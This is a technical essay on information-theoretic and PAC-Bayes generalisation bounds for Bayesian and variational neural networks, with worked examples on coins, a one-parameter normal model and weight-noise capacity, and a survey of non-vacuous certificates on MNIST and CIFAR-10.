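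This argument requires a non-negative loss, but not independent examples, a loss with light tails or a correct model. The cancellation works only if log P(W|S) is the sum of a term in the weights alone, a term in the data alone, and −γ times the training loss. A learner that approximates the Gibbs posterior generally has a further term that depends on both the weights and the data, and that term remains in the result. *The Method of Gaps* (Perlaza and Zou, 2024) gives exact expressions for arbitrary learners. These expressions use the Gibbs posterior as a reference and include extra terms of this kind.

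Both I and L are non-negative, so the average gap of a Gibbs learner is never negative. Aminian and colleagues also combine the equality with Xu and Raginsky's theorem. The equality gives I ≤ γ × gap, and the theorem gives gap² ≤ 2σ²I/n. Together,

gap ≤ 2σ²γ/n,

with no square root. For a loss between 0 and 1 this is γ/(2n). Xu and Raginsky had first reached √(γ/n) through differential privacy: changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(2γ/n), which limits I(S;W) to 2γ nats. With 50,000 examples and γ = √n, or about 224, the newer bound is 0.2 points and the older one 6.7 points. At γ = n they are 50 points and 100 points, so neither is much use at the value of γ that makes a Gibbs posterior Bayesian. The gap itself may be tiny there. The bounds keep growing with γ, while the true gap levels off as the learner approaches plain loss minimisation.

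The equality also implies that the gap on a mixture of sources is at least the average of the gaps on the separate sources. Aminian and colleagues offer this as a reason why pooling data from several domains can generalise badly. In their set-up, a whole training set may come from one domain while the test data come from the mixture. Whatever the weights learned about that one domain then counts as overfitting, even though it would help on test data from the same domain.

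Few learners in practice sample a Gibbs posterior exactly. The sampler closest to ordinary training is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with a calibrated amount of random noise added at every step. According to the same group's later paper, *Information-Theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2023), the continuous-time version converges to the Gibbs posterior under some conditions on the loss, and the discrete-time version comes close to it after enough steps. The equality therefore describes a limit that a good sampler approaches.

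### The cost of not knowing the truth

Suppose the model is well-specified in the full Bayesian sense, meaning that a true parameter θ is drawn from the prior and the n examples come from the model with that θ. A predictor sees the examples one at a time, gives a probability distribution for each before seeing it, and incurs the log loss. Its excess loss is its log loss minus that of a predictor that knows θ.

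The exact Bayesian predictor averages the model's predictions over the current posterior. When its probabilities for the successive examples are multiplied together, the product is p(S), the normaliser in Bayes' rule. Its total excess loss on a training set is therefore log p(S|θ) − log p(S). The average of that over θ and S is the mutual information between them:

expected total excess loss = I(θ;S).

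Haussler and Opper (1996) derive this identity in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* and trace it to earlier work. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) build a general theory of learning on it in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*. They interpret it to mean that the predictor can gain a nat of information about θ only by incurring a nat of error.

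The two coins from the first section, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, illustrate the identity. On the first toss, the predictor gives heads a 50% chance, and its expected log loss is 0.53 bits higher than if it knew which coin was being tossed. The excess falls to 0.21 bits on the second toss and 0.12 on the third. The total is 0.86 bits, which is exactly the information that three tosses provide about which coin it is.

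Only exact inference achieves this total. Haussler and Opper show that if a predictor assigns probability q(S) to the whole sequence, its expected total excess loss is I(θ;S) + KL(p(S)‖q(S)). Consider a predictor that gives heads probability 0.5 on the first toss and afterwards treats the likelier coin as certain. After a single head it predicts another head with probability 0.9, where the exact answer is 0.82. After a head and a tail it still treats one of the coins as certain, although the evidence is even. Its expected excess loss over the three tosses is 1.04 bits, and the additional 0.18 bits come entirely from replacing the posterior with a point estimate.

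If θ can take only finitely many values, the total cannot exceed the entropy of θ. For the coins, it is at most one bit, however many tosses follow. For a smooth model with d continuous parameters, the total keeps growing. *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (Clarke and Barron, 1990) found that it approaches (d/2) log n plus a constant for a given true θ, so the average per example goes to zero.

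That formula does not carry over to large networks, because Clarke and Barron's result applies when examples greatly outnumber parameters. The CIFAR-10 experiment has 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 examples, so (d/2) ln n is 8.9 million nats, or 178 nats per example. Ten-way labels contain at most 2.3 nats each, so together they can give no more than about 115,000 nats of information about the parameters. The identity holds at any size, but for large networks we need another way to find I(θ;S).

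### Minimum excess risk

The total over a sequence doesn't measure how well the predictor does after training. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) defines the minimum excess risk as the lowest expected loss achievable on the next example after seeing n others, minus the lowest expected loss achievable when θ is known. It depends on the prior, the model and the number of examples, not on the training method.

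For log loss, the minimum excess risk is the mutual information between θ and the next label Y, given the n examples already seen and the new input. In other words, it is what the next label would still teach about the truth. Each example teaches no more than the one before, so the last amount is at most the average:

minimum excess risk ≤ I(θ;S)/n.

After three tosses of the coin, the minimum excess risk on the fourth is 0.060 bits, and the bound gives 0.86/3 = 0.29 bits. For smooth models with d parameters, Xu and Raginsky show the risk falls as d/(2n), which is smaller than the bound by a factor of about log n.

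This result also gives bounds for other losses. For the error rate, the minimum excess risk is at most √(I/2), where I is the same conditional mutual information in nats. In the coin example, this bound is 14 percentage points. The true excess is 2.2 points, because the error rate is 12.2% and would be 10% if the coin were known. For squared error with outcomes between −b and b, the bound is 2b²I.

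In this setting, information about the source lowers the risk. A learner that ignores the three tosses has an excess log loss of 0.53 bits on the next toss. Keeping only the majority result reduces this to 0.067 bits, and keeping all three tosses reduces it to 0.060. The further improvement is small because the full record adds little information about the coin. Most of what it adds is about chance details of the sample, which neither raises nor lowers the risk as long as the learner correctly interprets what it has kept.

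Xu and Raginsky prove the general version, a data-processing inequality for risk. If the weights are computed from the data, no prediction made from the weights alone can beat the best prediction made from the data. Limiting information can therefore help only when the model is wrong or the learner uses the data less well than Bayes' rule does. This is in tension with Kunze and colleagues' argument, whose last step assumes the right model and exact inference, the case in which a limit can't help.

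The same paper contains a bound that looks very much like the one from 2017. Let W′ be a sample from the exact posterior, and suppose that the inputs carry no information about θ. If the loss of someone who treats W′ as the truth is σ-sub-Gaussian given the data, then

minimum excess risk ≤ √( 2σ² I(S;W′) / n ).

The right side has the same form as the bound on the gap, but the left side compares the best possible learner with someone who knows the truth. The gap instead compares one learner's test error with its training error. The information terms also differ, because I(S;W) in the 2017 theorem covers only chance features of the sample, while I(S;W′) also includes the information the weights contain about θ.

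All of this depends on the data coming from the model and the truth coming from the prior. Simeone and Romano likewise note that conditional mutual information is a meaningful measure of what a learner has yet to learn only if the prior and the likelihood are well-specified. When they are not, ordinary Bayesian inference may give inconsistent estimates and understate its uncertainty, according to *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). This is a common reason for using a Gibbs posterior with another loss or γ, since the equality for the gap does not require a correct model.

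### One parameter, worked in full

Estimating the mean of a normal distribution shows all of these quantities at once. The data are n = 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss of weight w on a number x is the log loss, (x − w)²/2 plus a constant. The exact posterior is normal with mean a·x̄ and variance a/n = 1/101, where x̄ is the average of the data and a = 100/101 is the shrinkage factor towards the prior mean.

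For any learner that returns a weight w equal to a·x̄ plus independent noise, the w² terms are the same in the training and test losses, so they cancel in the gap. The gap is therefore the covariance between w and the training average x̄, which is a × Var(x̄) = a/n = 0.0099 nats. The size of the noise doesn't affect the gap because the noise is independent of the data.

The size of the noise affects the information. With θ fixed, the part of the weight that depends on the data has variance a²/n, and a standard formula gives I = ½ ln(1 + r), where r is that variance divided by the variance of the noise. The sum I + L equals r. For a sample from the exact posterior, r equals a, so I is ½ ln(1 + a) = 0.34 nats, L is 0.65, and their sum divided by γ = 100 is 0.0099, so the equality holds.

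| What the learner returns | I(S;W), nats | (I + L)/100 | True gap | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sample from the exact posterior | 0.34 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| A sample with half the posterior variance | 0.55 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | 0.0074 |
| The posterior mean | infinite | infinite | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |

The last column is how much the loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows θ, averaged over the prior. Halving the variance doubles r, so the formula gives twice the true gap. With no noise, the weight determines x̄ exactly and the information is infinite. Adding noise makes the information finite here, but it raises the test loss and leaves the gap unchanged. The exact Bayesian predictor averages over the posterior instead of committing to one weight, and its excess loss is ½ ln(102/101) = 0.0049, just below that of the posterior mean.

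The learner with half the variance samples exactly from a different Gibbs posterior, the one with γ = 200 and a prior variance of ½, so (I + L)/200 gives the correct gap. The equality failed with γ = 100 only because that was the wrong γ for this learner. An approximate posterior for a network is generally not the exact Gibbs posterior for any choice of prior and γ.

Aminian and colleagues solve the same problem with squared error in any number of dimensions. Their gap also falls as 1/n, while an earlier bound based on the information in single examples falls only as 1/√n, even though it is tighter than Xu and Raginsky's.

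The divergence from the prior, which the Gibbs learner uses as its penalty, is a poor measure of information in this problem. If θ is 0, the average divergence of the exact posterior from the prior is 1.82 nats, of which only 0.34 is I(S;W). The other 1.47 measures how far the learner's typical output lies from the prior. If θ is 3, the average divergence rises to 6.2 nats, but the information and the gap don't change.

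When θ varies according to the prior, the information between the data and a sample from the exact posterior becomes ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats, which is the model's information. Of this, 1.96 nats are about θ and the same 0.34 nats are about chance features of the sample. The 2.31 nats also equal the Bayesian predictor's total excess loss over the 100 numbers, as the identity requires. The excess loss is ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats on the first number and 0.005 on the hundredth, and the first nine numbers account for half of the total.

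With these averaged quantities, I + L is 100, so the equality gives a gap of 1 nat, a hundred times the earlier one. This is correct because, when θ is drawn from the prior, a fresh data set also has a fresh θ, and the equality gives the gap between data from the old mean and data from a new one. To get the gap on new numbers with the same mean, θ has to be held fixed, and then the relevant amount of information is 0.34 nats.

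The model's information also does not reflect errors in the model. Suppose the data have variance 4 but the learner still assumes 1. The gap rises to 0.040 nats, and the equality still holds, with I + L = 3.96. If the data are normal, the learner's information about the accidents rises from 0.34 to 0.80 nats. The model's information stays at 2.31 nats because it depends only on the assumed prior, the assumed variance and n.

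## Noise on the weights as a capacity limit, and the step that assumes exact inference

Nobody can calculate a learner's information directly, so applying Xu and Raginsky's theorem to a network requires an upper limit on it. Adding noise to the weights may provide one. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), argued that a network generalises well if its weights hold much less information than the correct outputs for the training cases, and that Gaussian noise controls how much a weight can hold. Kunze and colleagues derived an explicit limit of this kind for mean-field training, but it applies to the model's information rather than the learner's.

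### One objective, two models

Kunze and colleagues begin with an ordinary Bayesian network. Each of its K weights has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σp². The variational posterior gives weight i a mean μᵢ, which training adjusts, and a variance σ², which for now is fixed and the same for every weight. Training maximises the expected log likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior. With σ² fixed, the only part of that divergence that can change is the sum of the squared means, so the objective is

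E[ log p(S | μ + noise) ] − Σ μᵢ²/(2σp²) + constant,

where the noise is normal with variance σ² and independent across weights. In practice this takes two small changes to ordinary training. The program adds random noise to the weights whenever it computes a gradient, and it penalises large weights, which is known as weight decay. Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), had already noted that a fixed posterior variance amounts to training with weight noise.

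The second model has an extra layer. Clean weights V come from the prior above. Normal noise with variance σ² turns them into noisy weights θ, and the network with weights θ generates the data. Suppose we want the most probable clean weights for a given training set. We would maximise

log p(S, V) = log E[ p(S | V + noise) ] + log p(V).

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside the expectation gives a lower bound on log p(S, V). This bound is the mean-field objective with V in place of μ. Mean-field training in the first model is therefore the same computation as point estimation of V with this bound in the second.

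The numbers that training returns need not be the most probable clean weights, because training maximises the lower bound and not log p(S, V) itself. For example, suppose a model has one weight, and V and the noise each have variance 1. The data are 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and x̄ is their average. Mean-field training returns 0.990x̄, but the most probable clean weight is 0.498x̄, because only half of the variation in θ comes from V.

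### The capacity formula

In the noisy model the data depend on the clean weights only through the noisy ones. The data processing inequality states that later steps in such a chain cannot add information about the earlier ones. The data therefore contain no more information about V than θ does:

I(S;V) ≤ I(θ;V) = (K/2) log(1 + σp²/σ²).

The formula on the right follows from the fact that a normal distribution with variance v has entropy ½ log(2πev). Each noisy weight has variance σp² + σ², or σ² once we know the clean weight. The difference between the two entropies is ½ log(1 + σp²/σ²) for each weight, and these differences add up across independent weights. The same formula gives the capacity of a communication channel with Gaussian noise.

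The formula depends only on the ratio of the two variances. Each weight can pass on half a bit if the variances are equal, one bit if the ratio is 3, and five bits if it is 1,023. The formula's main attraction is that it doesn't involve the architecture, the data or the number of examples, since the information between data and weights in a large nonlinear model is generally very hard to estimate.

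For the one-weight model, the capacity is 0.347 nats, and the 100 numbers contain 0.344 nats about the clean weight V, so they nearly reach the limit. The capacity limits only information about the clean weights. The same numbers contain 2.65 nats about the noisy weight θ, and that amount keeps growing as more data arrive.

Mean-field training usually learns the variances too, one for each weight. Kunze and colleagues also multiplied the KL penalty by a factor β, where β = 1 gives ordinary variational inference. With the prior variance set to 1, they found a noisy model that leads to this objective. In that model, the clean weights have variance 1/β, and each weight's noise variance is drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 + 2/β. They calculated the capacity numerically, counting information about both the clean weight and its noise variance.

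| β | Variance of a clean weight | Average noise variance | Capacity per weight, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 201 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 21 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.014 |

A heavier penalty gives a smaller capacity. At the top of the table, as β approaches zero, the capacity levels off at about 0.7 bits because the variance of the clean weights and the variance of the noise grow together. This is odd, because the penalty disappears in that limit and the objective approaches plain maximum likelihood, which can memorise random labels. Real training with a small β can shrink the noise on a weight as far as this improves the fit to the data. A weight with a typical size of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01 can pass on up to 6.6 bits. The figures in the table describe the noise that the model assumes, which can differ greatly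 from the noise that training produces.

### The model's information and the learner's information

The theorem concerns the learner's information, while the capacity formula limits the model's information I(S;V), where the data and the weights both come from the noisy model. Substituting the capacity into the theorem requires assuming that the learner's information is no larger than the model's.

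The training set S shares as much information with the returned weights W as with the clean weights V if the training sets come from the noisy model and the learner returns a sample from the exact posterior of V. S and W then have the joint distribution p(S)p(V|S), which is p(S,V), so I(S;W) equals I(S;V) and the capacity limits both. If either condition fails, the joint distribution is generally different and this argument no longer shows that the two are equal.

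High information between the data and the learner's output weakens the guarantee, but high information between the data and the true parameters is good because the data then reveal a lot about the truth, as Nokleby and Beirami (2021) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*. In their example, points lie between 0 and 1, and a hidden boundary, equally likely to be anywhere in that range, separates them into two classes. By their formula, weights that misclassify only 1% of points on average must contain at least 2.9 nats about the boundary, so limiting learned information to less than that would rule out this accuracy.

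The one-weight model illustrates the case where the data come from the noisy model but the learner does not sample from the exact posterior. The results below use log loss and are averaged over true weights drawn from the model.

| What the learner returns | I(S;W), nats | Gap | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of V from the exact posterior | 0.344 | 0.0050 | 0.505 |
| The trained mean, 0.990x̄ | infinite | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
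| The trained mean plus fresh noise of variance 1 | 0.544 | 0.0099 | 0.505 |

The exact sample respects the capacity of 0.347 nats. The trained mean does not, because x̄ can be recovered from it exactly. Even after someone adds fresh noise of the assumed size, the weight still contains 0.544 nats. The model is correct in all three rows, so the excess over the capacity comes entirely from inexact inference. (The exact sample also predicts poorly when used as a weight, since a clean weight says little about where the noisy one lies.)

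Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that "the assumption of exact inference is not met" in their training. They still think the bounds give a reason to expect variational inference to help generalisation, and that either of two remedies could close the gap between the assumption and their training.

One is to sample approximately from the exact posterior of a capacity-limited model instead of optimising a point estimate. They expect this to give the full bound in the limit of infinite training time. Judging by the one-weight model, the sampler has to return clean weights, because a sample of θ would contain 2.65 nats about the data, over seven times the capacity. Infinite training time removes only the error from inference. If the model is wrong, the capacity still refers to data that the real source does not produce.

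The other proposal is to set the model aside and work out how much information the training dynamics actually transfer. Kunze and colleagues have two reasons to think the dynamics matter. Weight decay improves generalisation without added noise, possibly because stochastic gradient descent already supplies some. Stopping training early keeps the weights near their starting point, which works much like a prior with limited variance.

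Progress on the second proposal is partial. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) explains that the randomness in plain stochastic gradient descent may come only from the starting weights, the choice of small batches and the order of the data, which makes the information hard to control. Researchers therefore add imaginary noise to the training path inside the proof and account for the difference it makes to the loss. Such proofs commonly fix the shape of the noise in advance. The 2026 paper lets the shape depend on earlier training, but recovers the simple form of the bound only under an extra condition on the noise.

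The theory of minimum excess risk also assumes exact inference. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022) observe in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* that variational results also depend on the approximation used, so the theory's guarantees do not carry over to them.

### Conditioning on the true weights

Even exact inference in a correct model leaves a smaller mismatch with Xu and Raginsky's theorem, which requires independent examples from one fixed source. In the noisy model the source depends on θ, which is random and shared by all the examples in a training set, so the examples are not independent when we average over θ. If the first 50 numbers in the one-weight example average 3, the next one will probably be near 3.

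The solution is to apply the theorem separately for each value of θ. Once we fix the true noisy weights, the examples are independent draws from a single source, and the learner is an ordinary learner on that source. (Fixing the clean weights would not be enough, since θ would still be random and the examples would still share it.) For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap for that source is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is the information between S and W with θ fixed. Because the square root is concave, averaging over θ gives

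average over θ of |gap| ≤ √( I(S;W|θ) / (2n) ).

It remains to show that I(S;W|θ) is no larger than the capacity. The information splits, as it did for the coins, into a part about the source, here θ, and a part about the accidents of the sample:

I(S;W) = I(θ;W) + I(S;W|θ).

Neither part can be negative, so conditioning on θ can only reduce the information. Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, use this inequality to connect Bayesian learning with the theory of the generalisation gap. For a learner that samples the exact posterior of the clean weights, the full chain is

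I(S;W|θ) ≤ I(S;W) = I(S;V) ≤ (K/2) log(1 + σp²/σ²).

So the capacity bounds the gap when inference is exact and the model is correct. The bound holds on average over truths drawn from the model, so the gap for a particular truth may be larger. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of truths can have a gap more than ten times the bound.

The capacity limit can be very loose. In the one-weight example, the exact sample contains 0.344 nats about the data, of which 0.342 are about θ. The theorem requires a bound only on the other 0.0025 nats, which concern the accidents of the particular sample, and the capacity is about 140 times that amount.

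Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also study how much accuracy a learner loses if it may take no more nats from the training set S than I(θ;S), the information S contains about the truth θ. This limit can rule out the best possible prediction. With normally distributed data and squared error, for example, that prediction is the posterior mean, which needs infinite information. But for a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that some learner within the limit has an expected loss at most √(I(θ;S)/(2n)) above that of someone who knows θ. The limit therefore need not reduce accuracy much when I(θ;S) is small compared with n.

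### Adding the noise for real

We can get nearly the same formula without any Bayesian assumption. Let M be the vector of means produced by any training method. Before using the network, we add fresh normal noise with variance σ² to every weight, so the deployed weights are W = M + noise. Xu and Raginsky list this kind of perturbation among the ways to control a learner's information. The data affect W only through M, so the data processing inequality gives I(S;W) ≤ I(M;W).

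The rest follows the capacity calculation. Once M is known, each deployed weight has the entropy of the noise, ½ log(2πeσ²). Without knowing M, weight i has a mean square of mᵢ² + σ², where mᵢ² is the mean square of its learned mean over training sets. Among all distributions with a given mean square, the normal distribution centred on zero has the highest entropy, so the entropy of weight i is at most ½ log(2πe(mᵢ² + σ²)). Subtracting and adding up over the weights gives

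I(S;W) ≤ ½ Σ log(1 + mᵢ²/σ²) ≤ (K/2) log(1 + m²/σ²),

where m² is the average of the mᵢ². The second inequality holds because the logarithm is concave.

This is the capacity formula with the mean square of the learned means in place of the prior variance. It limits the learner's own information, so Xu and Raginsky's theorem applies directly for any fixed source, even if the model is wrong. In the one-weight example, the trained means have a mean square of 1.97, and ½ log(1 + 1.97) is the 0.544 nats in the table. The original formula gave 0.347 because it used the prior variance of 1.

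Because m² is an average over training sets, a single trained network provides only an estimate of it. Clipping every mean to the range from −c to c guarantees that m² is at most c². In a related result, *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) bounds the information by the expected squared distance between the means and a reference point, divided by 2σ². With the reference at zero, this bound is slightly weaker than the capacity formula, allowing 0.5 nats per weight instead of 0.347 when m² = σ². But the reference can be any point chosen independently of the training data, such as the random starting weights, so that only the distance moved during training counts. The capacity formula permits the same change.

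The argument needs noise of a fixed size. If training also learns the variances, the amount of noise on a weight can itself carry information about the data, and the bound needs another term to account for this information.

Deploying noisy weights fits well with mean-field training, because the objective already averages the training loss over the noise and the theorem compares that average with the corresponding average on new examples. It fits less well with how people use the trained networks. Graves writes that ideally one would average the predictions over the posterior, but that using the single most probable weights works well in practice. Doing so switches the noise off, so the deployed weights are M itself and this bound on the information becomes infinite.

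Averaging predictions over many draws of the noise is safer. For squared error, Futami and colleagues use the fact that the loss of the averaged prediction equals the average loss of the individual predictions minus their variance. The averaged prediction therefore does at least as well on new examples as the noisy networks do on average, so an upper limit on their average test loss also applies to it.

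### How large the limit is for a network

Take a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, and suppose that each weight can pass on 0.45 bits, the capacity for ordinary variational inference with learned variances. To get that figure by adding fixed noise, the noise variance would have to be slightly larger than the mean square of the weights. The total is 450,000 bits, or about 312,000 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1 the bound on the gap is

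√( 312,000 / (2 × 50,000) ) = 1.77,

which is vacuous.

Ten-way labels for 50,000 examples contain at most 166,000 bits. Hinton and van Camp's rule of thumb requires the weights to hold much less than that, but here they may hold 450,000 bits, almost three times as much. This limit is too loose to help even with exact inference in a correct model. If the inputs carry no information about the true weights, all the model's information about them comes from the labels, so it is at most 166,000 bits whatever the noise.

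Stronger noise eventually makes the bound informative. The bound is 0.91 at 0.12 bits per weight, the figure for β = 10, and 0.31 at 0.014 bits. A gap of 10 percentage points allows 1,000 nats, or a thousandth of a nat per weight. The noise variance would then have to be about 500 times the mean square of the weights, so the noise on a typical weight would be about 22 times as large as the weight.

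Graves trained a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights on 3,696 utterances, adding noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.075 to the weights. If the trained weights had stayed as small as their starting values, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the capacity would be about 71,000 nats, or 19 per utterance. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the generalisation gap would then be 3.1, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Kunze and colleagues describe a total capacity of 330 kilobits as very small, but with 200 training images, their usual number, it would give a bound of 24.

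The formula grows in proportion to the number of weights, but the theorem divides it only by the number of examples. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) describes this as a known limitation that makes the classical bound vacuous for deep networks.

Some of the slack comes from treating all weights alike. The sum over separate weights is smaller when most of the learned means are close to zero. Suppose 1% of the million weights have means large enough to carry 0.45 bits each, the rest have mean zero, and the important weights are the same for every training set. The information is then at most 3,100 nats and the bound is 0.18. If a different random 1% matter for each training set, the limit rises to 4,300 nats and the bound to 0.21. Either bound would be a meaningful guarantee for a network that still predicts well with noise on all million weights.

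## Which guarantees survive when the posterior is variational

The capacity formula limits the information a learner extracts only if the learner samples from the exact posterior, which a mean-field learner does not do. But the KL penalty in the variational objective limits this information even when inference is inexact and the model is wrong.

### The KL penalty as a limit on information

Let p be the prior and q_S the variational posterior that training returns for the training set S. Training minimises the total log loss on S, averaged over weights drawn from q_S, plus the penalty KL(q_S‖p). Let q̄ be the average of q_S over all the training sets that might have turned up, which earlier formulas wrote as P(W). For any weights w,

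log[ q_S(w)/p(w) ] = log[ q_S(w)/q̄(w) ] + log[ q̄(w)/p(w) ].

Now draw w from q_S and average over both w and S. The left side becomes the average penalty, and the first term on the right becomes I(S;W). The last term depends only on the weights, which follow q̄ once we average over training sets, so it becomes KL(q̄‖p). This is the identity that Banerjee and Montúfar use, applied to variational training:

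E_S[ KL(q_S‖p) ] = I(S;W) + KL(q̄‖p).

The last term can't be negative, so the average penalty is never less than the learner's information. Xu and Raginsky's theorem then gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,

|average gap| ≤ √( E_S[KL(q_S‖p)] / (2n) ).

This holds only if the learner deploys weights drawn from q_S, not the means. The prior must also not depend on the data. If the prior were fitted to S until it matched q_S, the penalty would be zero however much information the weights contained about S. A random starting point is a legitimate prior mean, because the program draws it before using any data. With random batches, the penalty averaged over runs as well as training sets is still an upper bound, because the KL divergence is convex.

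The formula for adding noise to trained weights is a special case. Suppose the noise variance is fixed at σ², a weight's learned mean has mean square m² over training sets, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance v. The average penalty for that weight is

½[ (m² + σ²)/v − 1 + log(v/σ²) ].

The penalty is smallest when the prior variance is v = m² + σ², where it equals the earlier fixed-noise formula, ½ log(1 + m²/σ²). The penalty also covers learned variances, for which that formula needed an extra term. If the prior is poor, the penalty can be much larger than the information, as it was in the one-parameter problem.

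Many people multiply the divergence penalty by a factor β during training. The identity uses the unscaled divergence, which at β = 0.1 is ten times the penalty term in the objective.

### A bound for one training set

The average penalty runs over training sets that nobody has. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct") use the penalty on the one training set at hand. The version that García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, build on is due to Langford and Seeger, with a later improvement by Maurer. Let L_S(q) be the average training error of weights drawn from q, and L(q) their average test error. Let kl(a‖b) be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over training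 sets, every distribution q satisfies

kl( L_S(q) ‖ L(q) ) ≤ K, where K = [ KL(q‖p) + log(2√n/δ) ] / n.

Since kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)², this implies a simpler and weaker bound:

L(q) ≤ L_S(q) + √(K/2).

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality again, this time for distributions over weights with the training set held fixed. For any single w, the average of exp(n·kl(L_S(w)‖L(w))) over training sets is at most 2√n. This is still true if w comes from the prior, because the prior ignores the data. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the training set we get is one for which the prior average of this exponential is at most 2√n/δ. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives, for every q,

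KL(q‖p) ≥ n·E_q[ kl(L_S(w)‖L(w)) ] − log(2√n/δ).

Because kl is convex, its average over q is at least kl(L_S(q)‖L(q)), and the bound follows.

The posterior q comes in only at the last step, when S is already fixed, so it can depend on S in any way. The bound holds simultaneously for the exact posterior, a mean-field approximation and the result of a run that stopped too early.

High confidence adds little to the PAC-Bayes bound. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 9.1 nats. In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 predictors, Xu and Raginsky's general result required about 113,000 examples for a 95% guarantee. The PAC-Bayes bound requires about 2,900 if the prior gives each predictor equal probability.

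The PAC-Bayes bound is also closely related to variational training. A version by Catoni, which Pitas (2019) uses in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, fixes a number β > 0 in advance and gives

L(q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β L_S(q) − (KL(q‖p) + log(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − exp(−β)).

Minimising the right side is equivalent to minimising βn·L_S(q) + KL(q‖p). This is the variational objective when β = 1 and the log loss replaces the error rate. The log loss is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In practice, people train with the log loss and then calculate the bound for the error rate.

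### Certificates for networks with random weights

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first widely noticed guarantee of this kind for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with the ten digits merged into two classes. Their best bound on the error was about 16%, for networks with weights drawn from the posterior, whose test error was about 3%. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, learned the posterior means and variances by minimising the bound, and let the prior variance depend on the data. To keep the bound valid despite that dependence, they restricted the prior variance to a fixed grid and added a penalty for the choice. With their settings, the penalty for a prior variance of 0.01 is about 11 nats.

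Pitas tested which of these steps mattered by training networks with two hidden layers on versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten, five and two classes, using 50,000 examples for each. On MNIST, moving the prior mean from zero to the starting weights was enough to turn vacuous bounds into informative ones, because the penalty then depends only on how far the weights move in training. Learning a separate variance for each weight was barely better than using one variance for all of them. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous.

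The small gain from separate variances could come from poor optimisation or from the mean-field family itself. Pitas tested for poor optimisation by approximating the loss near the trained weights as quadratic, which gives the best mean-field variances in closed form. These variances improved the MNIST bounds by 5–10%, so ordinary variational training had not found the optimum. Choosing the prior variances with knowledge of the data improved the bounds by a further 5–10%. The resulting bounds are not valid, because the prior must not depend on the data, but they indicate how much a better prior could help. Even then the CIFAR-10 bounds were vacuous.

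García-Pérez and colleagues got further by training on objectives that follow the bound more closely, using mean-field posteriors and priors that did not depend on the data. Their best certificate for a ten-class MNIST classifier was an error of at most 31.5%. On CIFAR-10, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time, they certified errors of at most 73.8% for a network with 9,946 weights and 75.8% for one with 315,722. Both certificates are better than guessing, but the networks are poor classifiers. The smaller one was wrong on nearly 59% of its training pictures, and its penalty was only 0.051 nats per picture, or about 2,550 nats in all. For some deeper networks the penalty fell to zero, because the training objective was lowest when the posterior stayed at the prior and the network learned nothing.

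The certificate covers only networks with randomly sampled weights, which are not the best ones available. In one MNIST run, the certificate was an error bound of 33.5%, and these networks had a test error of 16.3%. The test error was 9.6% for the network with the mean weights and 9.3% when predictions were averaged over many sampled networks.

Another option is to train the prior on part of the data and calculate the certificate on the rest. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid this because, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the posterior hardly moves from such a prior, so the procedure amounts to an ordinary train-test split.

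The strongest recent certificates use a different kind of posterior, which puts all its probability on a single model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study language models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. They keep a pretrained model fixed, train a small set of adjustments to it, then round and compress the adjustments. The prior gives more probability to adjustments with shorter descriptions, so the penalty is roughly the length of the description. On BeaverTails, a dataset of 300,567 examples, their smallest adjustments gave certified errors of 16.9% to 22.6% across five models. Standard adjustments took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe and gave vacuous bounds.

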